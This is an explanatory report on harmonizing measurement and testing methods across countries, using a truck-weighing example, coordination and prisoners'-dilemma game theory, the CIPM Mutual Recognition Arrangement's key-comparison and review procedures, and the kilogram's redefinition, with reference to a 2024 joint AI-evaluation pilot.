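# Precedents for international harmonization of measurement and testing methods: metrology, drug testing, greenhouse-gas inventories and AI evaluation

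## Shared methods, shared limits and the temptation to misreport

International harmonization of measurement and testing methods means that countries agree to measure or test the same thing in the same way, so that they can compare their results. In autumn 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same AI model on the same set of school mathematics problems, and their first scores differed by more than five percentage points. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the gap arose because the institutes set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different methods to extract the final answer from the text.

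An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. The tester usually gives the model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and reports the share of tasks the model got right. Software called a harness connects the benchmark to the model. It words the questions, supplies any tools, cuts off long answers and picks out the part to score. Companies that build models, universities, independent research groups and government institutes all run evaluations. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists nine participants in one joint exercise of a network of such government bodies, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union.

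Governments met the same difficulty in older fields. The mutual recognition of national measurement standards, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) for drug testing, and the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for national greenhouse-gas inventories all rest on common methods, but no international authority can force a country to comply with any of them. Explaining why countries kept to the methods anyway, and why they still had to check each other's figures, requires some vocabulary and a little game theory.

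### Method, reference value, result, report and limit

A hypothetical bridge between two countries bars any truck heavier than 40,000 kilograms. Before the crossing, a haulier weighs each truck on a platform scale and gives the border officer a slip of paper with the weight on it.

The *method* is to zero the empty scale, park the truck on it with the engine off, and wait until the display settles. The *reference value* is a number the operator already trusts, such as the mass of a 20,000-kilogram steel block that a national laboratory has weighed. The operator puts the block on the scale to check whether the scale shows the same number. The *result* is the figure the scale shows for the truck, say 39,960. The *report* is the figure on the slip. The *limit* is the 40,000 on the sign.

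People often confuse methods with limits and results with reports, and the confusion matters most when governments negotiate. Two countries can share a weighing method and set different limits, such as 40 and 44 tonnes, without contradiction. They can also agree on a limit and achieve very little if their methods differ, because a country that weighs trucks with an empty tank will let heavier ones through than a country that weighs them full. The result and the report are normally the same number, but the haulier writes the slip, and no weighing procedure can make the haulier copy the number on the display.

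### Measurement uncertainty

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. "The weight of the truck" is too loose a description because it doesn't specify whether to include the driver, the fuel or the snow on the roof. The true value of a quantity depends on how people have defined it, according to the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the shared dictionary of measurement science published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML, 2012) and others. Two operators who disagree about whether to include the driver can therefore both weigh the truck perfectly and still get results 80 kilograms apart.

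An overview of the vocabulary from IMEKO, the International Measurement Confederation, defines measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value. If the scale shows 20,060 kilograms for the 20,000-kilogram block, its error is +60 kilograms, and the operator can correct for it.

The corrected weight is still uncertain, because repeated weighings of the same truck vary a little and the laboratory knew the block's mass only to within a few kilograms. Measurement uncertainty is the stated range within which the true value is believed to lie. Metrologists first work out a standard uncertainty, which is equivalent to a standard deviation. Suppose it is 50 kilograms here. They then multiply it by a number larger than one, which IAS (2022), an American body that accredits laboratories, defines as a coverage factor. The product is the expanded uncertainty. A factor of 2 is common, and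 it makes the full result 39,960 ± 100 kilograms. If the errors follow a bell curve, that range covers about 95% of cases.

That range runs from 39,860 to 40,060, which includes the limit. Assuming a bell curve, there is about one chance in five that the truck is too heavy. A better scale would narrow the range, but some trucks will always weigh close enough to the limit to leave doubt. Even with the same scale and procedure, one government may let through any truck with a reading below 40,000, while another requires a reading below 39,900 so that any doubt counts against the haulier.

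### Why countries keep to a common method

Suppose two countries, A and B, each have to choose between weighing methods X and Y. If they choose the same method, each accepts the other's weighing slips and saves 4 million a year on repeat weighings. Otherwise, they save nothing. Each cell of the table lists A's gain first and B's second. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
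|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

This is a coordination problem, because each party does best by doing what the other does. In *Coordination and collaboration*, the political scientist Arthur Stein (1982) called such situations dilemmas of common aversions, because the parties want to avoid the same outcome. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on. Any convention will do, as long as everyone expects everyone else to follow it.

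Most real cases are harder because the countries already have their own methods. Suppose A has always used X and B has always used Y, and changing methods costs 2 million a year in equipment and training.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | −2, −2 | 2, 4 |

Both countries still prefer either common method to none, but A now wants X and B wants Y, and each has a reason to hold out. Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the earlier paper almost unchanged, describes two kinds of rule that could settle the dispute. A rule can depend on who the parties are, in which case the powerful tend to get their way each time. It can also depend on circumstances, as when the car on the right goes first, so that every driver sometimes benefits. Stephen Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, found much the same dispute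 in radio, telecommunications and satellites, where governments disagreed over which of several efficient arrangements to adopt. He explained the outcomes by the governments' interests and relative power.

Timing also matters, because the 2 million is a cost of switching, which a country without an established method does not have to pay. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites the International Telegraph Convention of 1865, where delegates from twenty nations agreed on common standards before incompatible systems became established. Their situation was still close to the one in the first table.

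Once A and B have both settled on X, they lose most of their reason to argue over the choice. B would rather have had Y, but if it goes back to Y alone its gain falls from 2 to 0. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party keeps it because leaving would make that party worse off than staying. Stein used the term only for cases where the loss is immediate and follows from the departure itself. He contrasted this with the usage of the economist Lester Telser, who also counted agreements that parties keep for fear of how the others will respond later. In a coordination problem, Stein wrote, "any actor that departs from it hurts only itself". A country that drops a common method also does so openly, usually to pull the others towards the method it prefers, so the others don't need an inspector to detect it.

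### Why the same agreement does not keep reports honest

When both countries use X, each accepts the other's slips without weighing the trucks again. This produces the savings, but it also gives each country a second choice: it can report what its scales show, or it can shade the figures by moving them slightly in its hauliers' favour. Suppose shading brings a country 1 million a year in extra freight and costs the other country 2 million in road damage.

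| Both use X | B reports truthfully | B shades |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports truthfully** | 4, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **A shades** | 5, 0 | 3, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 million by shading, and the same holds for B. So both shade and end up with 3 and 1, although truthful reports from both would have given them 4 and 2. This is the prisoners' dilemma, the best-known model in the study of cooperation. Duncan Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating it as the only problem of cooperation. He argued that coordination games and prisoners' dilemmas have different implications for how stable an international arrangement is and what institutions it needs. Stein drew a similar distinction. Coordination can rest on convention alone, but to escape a prisoners' dilemma the parties need to define cheating explicitly and have a way to detect it, which is why arms control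 treaties devote so many pages to verification.

One agreement can contain both games. In the cell where both countries shade, B's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it went back to Y, because neither country would accept the other's slips and shading would no longer matter. A would do even worse by switching to Y, which is foreign to it, so neither country leaves. Both keep using the common method and name it correctly on every slip, but the numbers are unreliable. An observer who counted only how many countries had adopted X would consider the agreement a complete success.

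If the damage from the other side's shaded reports rose from 2 million to more than 3 million, B would do better to leave, and the dishonest reports would end the agreement on the method too.

Some theorists hold that cooperation can emerge in a prisoners' dilemma without any agreement, provided that the same players meet repeatedly. Stein doubted that this argument applied to international politics, where the stakes are high and states can cease to exist. His doubts apply less to truck scales or laboratory tests, where countries deal with each other year after year and nobody's survival is at risk. A harder problem is that players can respond to each other's last move only if they can see it, and a misreported result looks exactly like an honest one.

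Someone therefore has to check whether the slip is accurate. Suppose that a reviewer catches shading with probability *p*, and that the other country then refuses the offender's slips for the following year. Shading gains A 1 million and the refusal costs it 4 million, so shading stops paying once *p* exceeds one in four. B can go back to its own method for the year, which reduces its net loss to 2 million, so *p* has to exceed one in two. On these numbers, the country that benefits least from the common method needs the closest review. Review can make truthful reporting self-enforcing in Telser's sense, through the fear of later consequences, but not in Stein's, because a false report does no immediate harm to the country that makes it.

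### Honest error, selective reporting and falsification

A wrong report need not be a lie, and the right check depends on what went wrong.

*Honest error* is a mistake that the reporter does not know about, for example because the scale has drifted or the operator has forgotten to zero it. The steel block exposes such errors quickly, and the haulier has good reason to help, since a scale that reads too high loses him business.

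*Selective reporting* is harder to catch, because every number in it is genuine. If a truck really weighs 40,040 kilograms and the scale's readings have a standard deviation of 50 kilograms, a single weighing will come out at 40,000 or less about 21% of the time. If the haulier weighs the truck three times and writes down the lowest reading, the chance rises to about 51%, and with five weighings to about 70%. Testing the scale with the block would not reveal this. The border officer needs a list of all the weighings, or a commitment beforehand on how many there would be. The Singapore AI Safety Institute records that the institutes in the 2024 test discussed taking similar steps by registering experiments before running them and agreeing on how to report negative results.

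Misreporting is hard to distinguish from honest error in practice. An operator who repeats a weighing only when the figure looks suspiciously high may believe he is being careful, but his reports will be too low on average.

*Falsification* means that the reporter invents a reading or alters a real one. Neither the block nor a rule about the number of weighings helps against it. To detect it, the checker has to obtain the scale's own record or weigh the truck again.

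### Four kinds of review

Review here means any check of a reported result by someone other than the reporter. It comes in four kinds.

| Kind of review | What happens | What it detects well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Several parties measure the same object, and a coordinator sets their results side by side, usually against a reference value | Honest error in instruments and procedures | Anything that a party does to its everyday results |
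| Inspection | A visitor examines the site, the instruments and the original records | Discarded readings, altered or invented entries | Acts that left no trace, and sites that nobody visited |
| Expert examination | Specialists read the submitted report and its calculations | Wrong formulas, omissions, implausible figures | False inputs that look plausible |
| Independent measurement | Someone determines the same quantity without using the reporter's data | A large departure from the truth, whatever its cause | Small departures, and the cause of any departure |

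Participants in a comparison know which object is the test, so a haulier can put his best operator on the scale that day and go back to careless work the next. A good result shows that he can weigh correctly, but not whether he usually does.

Independent measurement seems the most powerful of the four, since it needs no cooperation from the reporter, but it is often much less precise than the measurement it checks. Suppose the bridge deck has sensors with an expanded uncertainty of 1,000 kilograms. The slip gives 39,900 ± 100 kilograms and the sensors give 40,600. The difference of 700 kilograms is less than the combined uncertainty of about 1,005 (the square root of the sum of the squares), so the officer has no case against the haulier. A sensor reading of 42,000 would differ from the slip by 2,100 kilograms, enough to show that the slip was wrong, but the officer would still have to send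 someone to the weighing station to find out whether the scale or the haulier was at fault.

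## How national measurement institutes came to accept each other's certificates

Seventeen states signed the Metre Convention in May 1875. The treaty created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, after its French name), a laboratory at Sèvres near Paris, and put two bodies in charge of it. Member states vote in the General Conference, while a small group of experts, the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), supervises the laboratory. In 1889 the first General Conference adopted one metal bar as the international metre and one metal cylinder as the international kilogram. BIPM had compared each country's copies with these prototypes and reported the differences to the delegates. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) describes this as the first formal international comparison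 of length and mass standards.

### The inch before and after 1959

Members of the convention could keep their own units. The United States joined at once and Britain in 1884, and both kept the inch and the pound. From 1893 American officials derived the yard from the metre, which made the inch 25.4000508 millimetres. Britain defined its yard by a bronze bar that was slowly shrinking, and in the 1920s the British inch measured about 25.39996 millimetres. The two inches differed by just under four parts in a million, and the two pounds by about two parts in ten million.

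A cloth merchant would never notice a difference of four parts in a million, but a toolmaker might. Machine shops check their instruments against gauge blocks, small steel blocks of known length with faces so flat that the blocks cling together and can be stacked to almost any length. On a 100-millimetre block, the difference comes to 0.4 micrometres, roughly the tolerance of a good block. The Swedish toolmaker Carl Edvard Johansson, whose blocks set the standard for the trade, began making them in inch sizes around 1912 and took the inch to be exactly 25.4 millimetres, a round number between the two official values. The British standards body adopted this value for industrial use in 1930, and its American counterpart followed in 1933.

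In 1959 the national laboratories of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa agreed on a yard of exactly 0.9144 metres, which made the official inch equal to Johansson's, and a pound of exactly 0.45359237 kilograms. Most precision engineering already used that inch, so the switch required little change. American land surveyors kept the old foot because their maps gave positions as distances of up to millions of feet from a fixed origin. Changing the foot by two parts in a million would have moved a point two million feet from the origin by four feet. American agencies retired the old foot only at the end of 2022.

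Agreeing on the inch was a coordination problem with a convenient compromise. No country could gain by secretly using a different inch, so the agreement needed no inspectors. But a buyer in one country cannot tell from a common definition alone whether a laboratory in another can measure an inch correctly.

### Why the institutes wanted a wider arrangement

A national metrology institute keeps its country's measurement standards and calibrates instruments for manufacturers and other laboratories. To calibrate an instrument, the institute compares its readings with a standard and records the differences, with their uncertainty, on a certificate. For much of the twentieth century, regulators often gave little weight to certificates from other countries' institutes.

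The American market caused the most trouble, according to *The CIPM MRA* (Henson 2015), an account by a BIPM director. Many American regulators accepted only calibrations traceable to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This meant expense and delay for foreign manufacturers and unwanted calibration work for NIST. From the early 1980s the institutes of the large trading nations made bilateral agreements with NIST, often after comparing their standards with NIST's. The CIPM had noticed the trend by 1983 but hesitated to interfere in matters between sovereign states. It also saw where the trend would lead, since 38 countries would need 703 bilateral agreements to cover every pair, and small countries did not trade enough to secure them.

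Two other developments added pressure. Commercial laboratories increasingly sought accreditation, formal recognition by an outside body that a laboratory is competent. Accreditation bodies needed to know which national institutes they could trust as the source of a calibration, and their international association, ILAC, asked for a database. Meanwhile, the institutes of Europe, Asia and the Americas had formed regional organisations and begun to run their own comparisons, which nobody had linked to the worldwide ones.

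The General Conference adopted the principles of a common arrangement in 1995, the year the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade came into force. Drafting took four more years. Henson recalls that many institutes were not used to having foreign colleagues review their abilities, and that some took time to become comfortable with the idea.

### What the directors signed

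On 14 October 1999 the directors of institutes from 38 countries, together with two international organisations, signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA). In the first part, the signatories recognise how closely their national standards agree. In the second, they recognise the validity of each other's calibration certificates, within the ranges and uncertainties listed in a public database. An institute may sign up to the first part alone.

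The official text, BIPM's *Reconnaissance mutuelle des étalons nationaux de mesure* (2003), states that the arrangement is a technical one between directors of institutes and not a diplomatic treaty. The signatories accept that it creates no binding rights or obligations in national or international law. An institute can leave on six months' notice. Its signature does not commit regulators or any other agency in its country, so an American regulator that required a NIST certificate in 1998 could lawfully still require one in 2000. Each institute remains solely responsible for its own measurements, which the other signatories do not guarantee.

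In November 2026 BIPM counted 262 participating institutes, including "designated" institutes, which are responsible for particular quantities on behalf of a country's main institute.

### A key comparison, step by step

The evidence behind the arrangement comes mainly from key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same thing and publish how far each result lies from a reference value. The CIPM has ten consultative committees of specialists, most of which cover a single field, such as length, mass or chemistry. The committees choose key comparisons that test the main techniques in their field and appoint a pilot institute to run each one, following BIPM's guidance in *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021).

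The pilot institute first writes a protocol. It describes the object that will travel between the institutes, how to unpack and handle it, what to measure and under what conditions, and which sources of uncertainty every participant has to evaluate. It also sets out how the pilot will calculate the reference value, so nobody can choose a calculation afterwards to suit a particular result. The protocol does not have to prescribe how an institute measures the object. One laboratory may measure a gauge block by counting wavelengths of laser light while another compares it with a block it already trusts. The comparison tests whether independently built standards agree, and a single prescribed technique could hide an error that all the participants shared. The institutes have therefore harmonized only the units, the handling of the travelling object and the way to state an uncertainty.

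The object then travels either in a loop from one institute to the next or out from the pilot and back again. Couriers carry delicate standards by hand. Circulation should take no more than eighteen months, which is one reason the committees often admit only about three institutes from each region. Salzenstein and colleagues explain that the pilot measures the object repeatedly along the way to see whether it has changed.

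Each institute sends its result to the pilot within six weeks of finishing its measurements. The report excludes any value without a complete uncertainty budget, which lists every source of uncertainty and its size. Participants submit before they see anyone else's figures, but the pilot collects all the results and usually measures the object as well.

The pilot then writes a confidential report, called Draft A, that names each institute beside its result. Once all participants agree on the text, it becomes Draft B and goes to the consultative committee for approval. BIPM then publishes the final report in its database, where anyone can see how far off each institute's result was.

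Institutes that did not take part in the worldwide comparison can join a regional one that uses a different object. At least two institutes should take part in both to link them. If a linking institute's results run 5 nanometres above the worldwide reference value, the regional coordinator can subtract 5 nanometres from that institute's regional result to estimate what the worldwide reference value would be for the regional object. The link adds some uncertainty.

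### Reference value and degree of equivalence

Suppose that institute *i* reports the value xᵢ with standard uncertainty uᵢ. The simplest reference value would be the plain average, but that would give a rough measurement as much influence as a precise one. A common alternative is the weighted mean, in which each result counts in proportion to 1/uᵢ²:

x_ref = Σ(xᵢ / uᵢ²) / Σ(1 / uᵢ²)

If the results are independent of each other, the standard uncertainty of this mean is

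u(x_ref) = 1 / √Σ(1 / uᵢ²)

An institute that halves its stated uncertainty quadruples its weight, so overconfident institutes get too much weight. The pilot therefore has to check whether the results scatter about as much as their stated uncertainties imply. The usual method is to add up the squared deviations, each divided by uᵢ². For five institutes, the sum should exceed 9.5 only one time in twenty.

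The degree of equivalence is the deviation from the reference value, together with the expanded uncertainty of that deviation:

dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref

U(dᵢ) = 2 × √(uᵢ² − u(x_ref)²)

Uncertainties normally add, but the formula has a minus sign because the institute's own result is part of the weighted mean. If the result is too high, it pulls the reference value up with it, so the two vary together and the gap between them is less uncertain than the result alone. If the pilot left an institute's result out of the mean, the sign changes to plus. The 2 is the usual coverage factor. These formulas apply equally to comparisons of kilogram standards, and would apply to AI test scores if each score came with a sound uncertainty.

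A deviation smaller than U(dᵢ) is no reason to doubt the institute. A larger one may still be due to chance, because about one sound result in twenty will fall outside a 95% range. In measurements of light, a single comparison can cover many wavelengths, so BIPM guidance allows larger deviations at up to one point in twenty, provided they show no pattern.

### A worked example with an outlier

The following figures are invented. Five institutes measure a gauge block with a nominal length of 100 millimetres, and each reports how far the block exceeds that length, in nanometres.

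| Institute | Result xᵢ | Standard uncertainty uᵢ | dᵢ with E in the mean | dᵢ with E left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 10 | −24 ± 17 | −7 ± 15 |
| B | 50 | 10 | −10 ± 17 | +7 ± 15 |
| C | 61 | 20 | +1 ± 39 | +18 ± 38 |
| D | 25 | 20 | −35 ± 39 | −18 ± 38 |
| E | 103 | 10 | +43 ± 17 | +60 ± 24 |

The weighted mean of all five results gives a reference value of 60 nanometres. The squared deviations add up to 28, far above the threshold of 9.5, so the five institutes cannot all be right about their uncertainties. E seems most likely to be wrong, but A also appears to be wrong, because its result deviates from the reference value by 24 nanometres and its expanded uncertainty is only 17.

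When the pilot leaves E out, the reference value falls to 43 nanometres, with a standard uncertainty of 6.3. The four remaining results agree well, since their squared deviations add up to 2.6, below the threshold of 7.8 for four institutes. A's result had looked wrong only because E's, with its small stated uncertainty, had pulled the reference value upwards. E stays in the published table with a deviation of 60 nanometres, two and a half times its expanded uncertainty.

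The calculation does not prove that E made the error, because four institutes that bought their reference blocks from the same supplier could all have the same error. For this reason, BIPM describes a reference value as usually a close but not necessarily the best approximation to the true unit, and accepts that a single participant's value may be closer.

Standards at different institutes can agree very closely. Salzenstein and colleagues cite a comparison between BIPM and Finland's institute, reported in 2021. The institutes' two 10-volt standards agreed within a combined standard uncertainty of 2.5 parts in ten billion, or 2.5 billionths of a volt.

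### What an institute may change after an anomalous result

Before the pilot circulates any results, it looks for values that seem anomalous and asks the institutes that reported them to check for numerical errors. Under BIPM's guidance, the pilot may not tell them the size or direction of the discrepancy. An institute that knew its value was 60 nanometres too high would look for mistakes that had raised it, and might stop once it had found enough to explain the difference. If the institute finds no numerical error, the result stands.

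Once Draft A is out, an institute may correct reporting errors in its result, such as a misprint or a wrong unit prefix. It may not withdraw a discrepant result unless the cause lies outside its laboratory, for example if the travelling object drifted or broke. The participants can change or remove a value on any other ground only if they all agree and either the object clearly failed or some other event made the measurement invalid. An institute that considers its result unrepresentative can ask for a new comparison with the pilot or another participant, which counts as a separate exercise.

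The committees add rules for their own fields. BIPM's guidance for length measurements lets an institute withdraw or change its result until the pilot has received everyone's figures and the last deadline has passed. For measurements of light, BIPM's *Guidelines for CCPR Key Comparison Report Preparation* (2019) provide a separate round before Draft A in which participants verify their reported results.

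These rules prevent most selective reporting. A small bias remains where the pilot queries only values that look odd, because an institute whose mistake brought its result closer to the others will not be asked to recheck it.

### Capability claims and quality systems

Customers usually want to know what an institute can do for them, rather than how it did on one gauge block, so each institute publishes capability claims (officially "calibration and measurement capabilities"). Each claim specifies one measurand, a range and the smallest uncertainty that an ordinary customer can expect, usually at a confidence level of 95%. In November 2026 the database held 26,448 claims, along with 1,290 key comparisons and 786 supplementary comparisons, which cover needs that the key comparisons do not.

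Other institutes examine a claim before BIPM publishes it. BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024) sets out two rounds of review, the first by experts from the institute's own region and the second open to the other regional organisations. If a reviewing region asks for changes, the institute revises the claim and the reviewing regions vote, and one negative vote stops it. Comparison results are the preferred evidence, but reviewers can also rely on publications, joint projects and reports from laboratory visits.

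They need the other evidence because a comparison covers only part of what an institute offers. Metrologists use the phrase "how far the light shines" for the range of claims a comparison can support. That range is not always settled. Yamazawa (2025), in *JCRB Report*, mentions an inquiry about what evidence would support claims for masses above 50 kilograms and whether the specialists had a guideline on it. The JCRB is the joint committee through which the regions and BIPM run the reviews.

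Acceptance of an institute's certificates also depends on its quality system: its written procedures, training records, maintenance schedules and internal checks, normally under the international laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025. The regional organisation reviews this system, either through its own experts or with the help of an accreditation body. Henson reports that in the Asia-Pacific region, where most institutes are accredited, the regional review and accreditation share assessors and evidence.

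A comparison may reflect an institute's best work, but a capability claim must describe a service available to customers under normal conditions. An institute may offer a few favoured clients an exceptionally precise calibration, but it cannot put the arrangement's logo on that certificate. The quality review is meant to show whether everyday work follows the procedures the claim is based on.

### When a comparison contradicts a claim

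If institute E had claimed an expanded uncertainty of 20 nanometres for calibrating such blocks, its deviation of 60 nanometres would be too large for that claim. BIPM would give it four options: state a larger uncertainty, show within six months that it has removed the cause of the deviation, withdraw the claim temporarily, or delete it. With these invented figures, E would have to claim an uncertainty of about 59 nanometres for its result to be just compatible with the reference value.

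An institute that wants to raise its stated uncertainty needs only the approval of the responsible chair in its region, who must verify that the increase is large enough. If it later wants to lower the figure again, it must go through the full two-stage review.

If an institute does not act on a discrepancy, any participant can point it out, and the pilot then writes to the institute and copies in the regional and worldwide committees. The regional organisation has ninety days to present a plan for correcting the problem. If the plan has not worked within six months of the discovery, the regional organisation must ask for the claim to be suspended, which metrologists call "greying out". A suspended claim disappears from the public database for up to five years. The institute can have it restored by showing that it has found and solved the problem; otherwise BIPM deletes it. A published claim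 is also suspended if reviewers ask for a visit to confirm it and the parties reach no agreement within a year.

The signatories introduced suspension in or soon after 2005. Henson reports that some claims stayed suspended for so long that the committees had to write formal procedures for reinstating or deleting them. He gives no number and names no institute. The joint committee receives the current figures at each meeting. Registered users of the database can see the records, but the public cannot, so a customer cannot tell a suspended claim from one the institute never made. Some suspensions also have innocent causes, such as a laboratory move or a paused service, so even a full count would not show how often institutes had overstated their abilities.

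### The cost of checking each other

The institutes do most of this review themselves, and it takes a great deal of work. Henson writes that the directors had expected a heavy load in the first years, but not that it would continue as new countries and new fields such as chemistry joined. The workload also varies by country. By April 2022, German institutes had taken part in 798 of the 1,767 registered comparisons, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page from AIST, the research institute that houses Japan's metrology institute. Japan was second with 563, and Australia was tenth with 334.

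A working group of directors and officials reviewed the arrangement in 2016. Its report, CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016), called the arrangement a great success but concluded that the total effort should not rise further and should fall where possible. It recommended long-term timetables for comparisons, fewer participants in each, and lighter review of low-risk claims. It also asked institutes to measure success by the share of their services that the claims covered, rather than by the number of claims, some of which had been split into artificially small pieces. The chemists' committee, however, had decided in April 2016 to keep the full interregional round of review, because not every region yet had the necessary expertise.

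The reforms had some effect. BIPM's *CIPM MRA* (2022), a summary for the General Conference, reported that the median review of a claim took less than 100 days and that delays in completing key comparisons had halved. Since 2015, the number of claims has grown by only about 10%, while the number of comparisons has grown by 57%. Part of the difference arises because institutes now combine into one table what they used to list as many separate claims.

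Reviews and comparisons still ran late or went unfinished. Yamazawa counted 67 occasions on which a regional organisation lost its right to review a claim, 42 because it had not replied to the request and 23 because it had agreed to review but did not finish. Some claims passed the interregional stage without review because no other region had volunteered, even after a three-week extension. A comparison of fluid-flow standards that began in 2013 was still at Draft B in June 2025. When the joint committee asked about comparisons more than five years old, it learned that seven had been abandoned. In May 2026 the temperature specialists' agenda still included difficulties and delays in reviewing claims (Bojkovski, 2026, *CCT WG-CMC Meeting*).

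Reviewing claims benefits all the signatories, but each is better off if someone else does it. Although the arrangement can remove a bad claim, a region that neglects to review a claim loses only its say over that claim.

### Loss of recognition as a sanction

The arrangement has no legal enforcement. Disagreements go from the technical committees up to the CIPM, no court has a role, and nobody can fine an institute or compel it to correct its work. Institutes still have a commercial reason to behave well, because an institute that loses a claim loses something its customers will pay for.

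Korea's institute has published estimates of the savings from the arrangement, which Henson repeats. A Korean company was building two offshore oil platforms for a Russian project, and their roughly 10,000 measuring instruments had to meet Russian rules. The Russian institute accepted calibration in Korea because both countries took part in the arrangement, which saved an estimated 16 million dollars, or about 1,600 dollars per instrument. A similar project for an oil company in the United States saved an estimated 11 million. The institute has an interest in showing that its work saves money, and these examples are selected successes. But they indicate what a manufacturer could lose if its national institute were no longer recognised for the relevant measurement.

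Accreditation extends the effect. Since 2013 ILAC has pointed to the BIPM database in its policy as a source of internationally accepted calibrations, and by 2015 the policy covered some 49,000 accredited laboratories worldwide. When a claim is removed from the database, laboratories that relied on it have reason to take their instruments to another institute, even without an official order.

Institutes keep to the common units and comparison procedures because an institute that departed from them would immediately find its certificates harder to use. This makes the units and procedures self-enforcing in Stein's strict sense. An exaggerated claim, however, brings in business until someone exposes it, and institutes keep their claims modest because of how others would respond. That deterrent depends on comparisons taking place often enough, on reviewers reading the claims, and on a regional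 organisation being willing to ask for the suspension of one of its own members' claims.

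## The kilogram and ozone: when an agreed standard is not enough

Instruments that measure ground-level ozone agreed closely around the world for decades, but all their readings were slightly too low. They shared an error, as institutes can when their reference blocks come from the same supplier. For the kilogram, by contrast, skilled laboratories work from one exact definition and still get different results.

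### From a metal cylinder to the Planck constant

A platinum-iridium cylinder adopted in 1889 defined the kilogram until 2019. Over a century, the masses of its official copies drifted from its own by roughly 50 micrograms. Nobody could tell whether the copies had gained mass or the cylinder had lost some, because the cylinder's mass was one kilogram by definition.

A new definition of the kilogram, in force since 20 May 2019, fixes the Planck constant, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A joule second is a kilogram times a square metre per second. Since other definitions already fix the metre and the second, fixing this number also fixes the kilogram.

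In principle, any institute can now make its own kilogram without going to Sèvres. Metrologists call this "realizing" the unit. It takes an elaborate experiment, because the kilogram is defined by the Planck constant rather than by a physical object. BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) describes two methods.

A *Kibble balance* weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. The object sits on a pan attached to a coil of wire in a magnetic field, and the operator adjusts the current *I* until the force on the coil supports the weight:

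mg = BLI

Here *g* is the local acceleration due to gravity, *B* the strength of the field and *L* the length of the wire. Nobody can measure *B* and *L* well enough, so the operator gets rid of them with a second measurement. Moving the coil through the same field at speed *v* generates a voltage *U* = *BLv*. Combining the two equations gives

m = UI / (gv)

The operator measures the speed with a laser and the electrical quantities against two quantum effects that depend on the Planck constant and the charge of the electron. The charge cancels out of the product of voltage and current, *UI*, so the product relates the mass to the Planck constant. China's institute uses a similar instrument called a joule balance.

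The other method counts atoms. It needs a nearly perfect sphere of almost pure silicon-28, about 94 millimetres across. The atoms form a lattice of cubic cells, with eight atoms to a cell. If *V* is the sphere's volume and *a* the width of a cell, which X-rays can measure, the sphere contains 8*V*/*a*³ atoms. The institute multiplies this number by the mass of one atom, which it calculates from the Planck constant and other well-known constants. It then corrects for defects in the crystal and adds the mass of the thin layer of oxide and other deposits on the surface.

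### Three comparisons of the new kilogram

In 2017 the CIPM's committee for mass reviewed the eight measurements of the Planck constant that would be used for the new definition of the kilogram. Some differed by as much as four standard uncertainties (Stock and Davidson, 2026, *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*). Kilograms made using those experiments would have differed by up to 70 micrograms (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022, *Dissemination of the Kilogram Following Its Redefinition*). The committee therefore arranged a series of key comparisons.

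Each institute measures the mass of one or two of its own standards with its own experiment, then sends the standards to BIPM. BIPM weighs them against each other and against its platinum-iridium working standards. The table gives the results in micrograms, as deviations from the old kilogram, which those working standards preserve. The two right-hand columns compare Canada's institute, NRC, which uses a Kibble balance, with Germany's, PTB, which uses silicon spheres.

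| Comparison | Institutes | Lowest and highest result | Reference value | Gap between NRC and PTB | Standard uncertainty of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | −40 and +54 | −19 | 37 | 17 |
| 2021 | 9 | −46 and +48 | −15 | 50 | 18 |
| 2024 | 10 | −51 and +10 | −11 | 28 | 18 |

Many of the extreme results had large stated uncertainties, so the overall spread is less alarming than it looks. Korea's +54 in 2019 had a standard uncertainty of 107. By the usual test, the results in all three sets scatter no more than their uncertainties allow. In 2024 the squared deviations added up to 5.5, below the threshold of 16.9.

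That test can miss a disagreement between two precise laboratories when the others are less precise. NRC and PTB stated the smallest uncertainties in 2019 and 2021, and in 2021 their results differed by nearly three times the standard uncertainty of the difference. The comparison could not show whether NRC, PTB or both were wrong.

PTB later found a fault in its own analysis. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026), in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, report that the software interpreting its X-ray spectra had overestimated the background signal and so underestimated the oxygen on the spheres' surfaces. Correcting this raised the calculated mass of the surface layers by about 14 micrograms, or 18%. Old data indicate that the same fault had affected PTB's results in 2019 and 2021. The correction accounts for about half of the 28-microgram rise in PTB's result between the last two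 comparisons.

Other discrepancies remain unexplained. PTB and BIPM still disagree by about 12 micrograms on the difference in mass between the two standards that PTB sent. Similar discrepancies had appeared in both earlier comparisons, and PTB searched for the cause in 2023 and 2024 but found no clear answer. One of China's two standards came out 195 micrograms away from the other. The Chinese institute rechecked its figures and found nothing wrong, so it agreed with BIPM to leave that standard out of the calculation, though the published report still lists the result.

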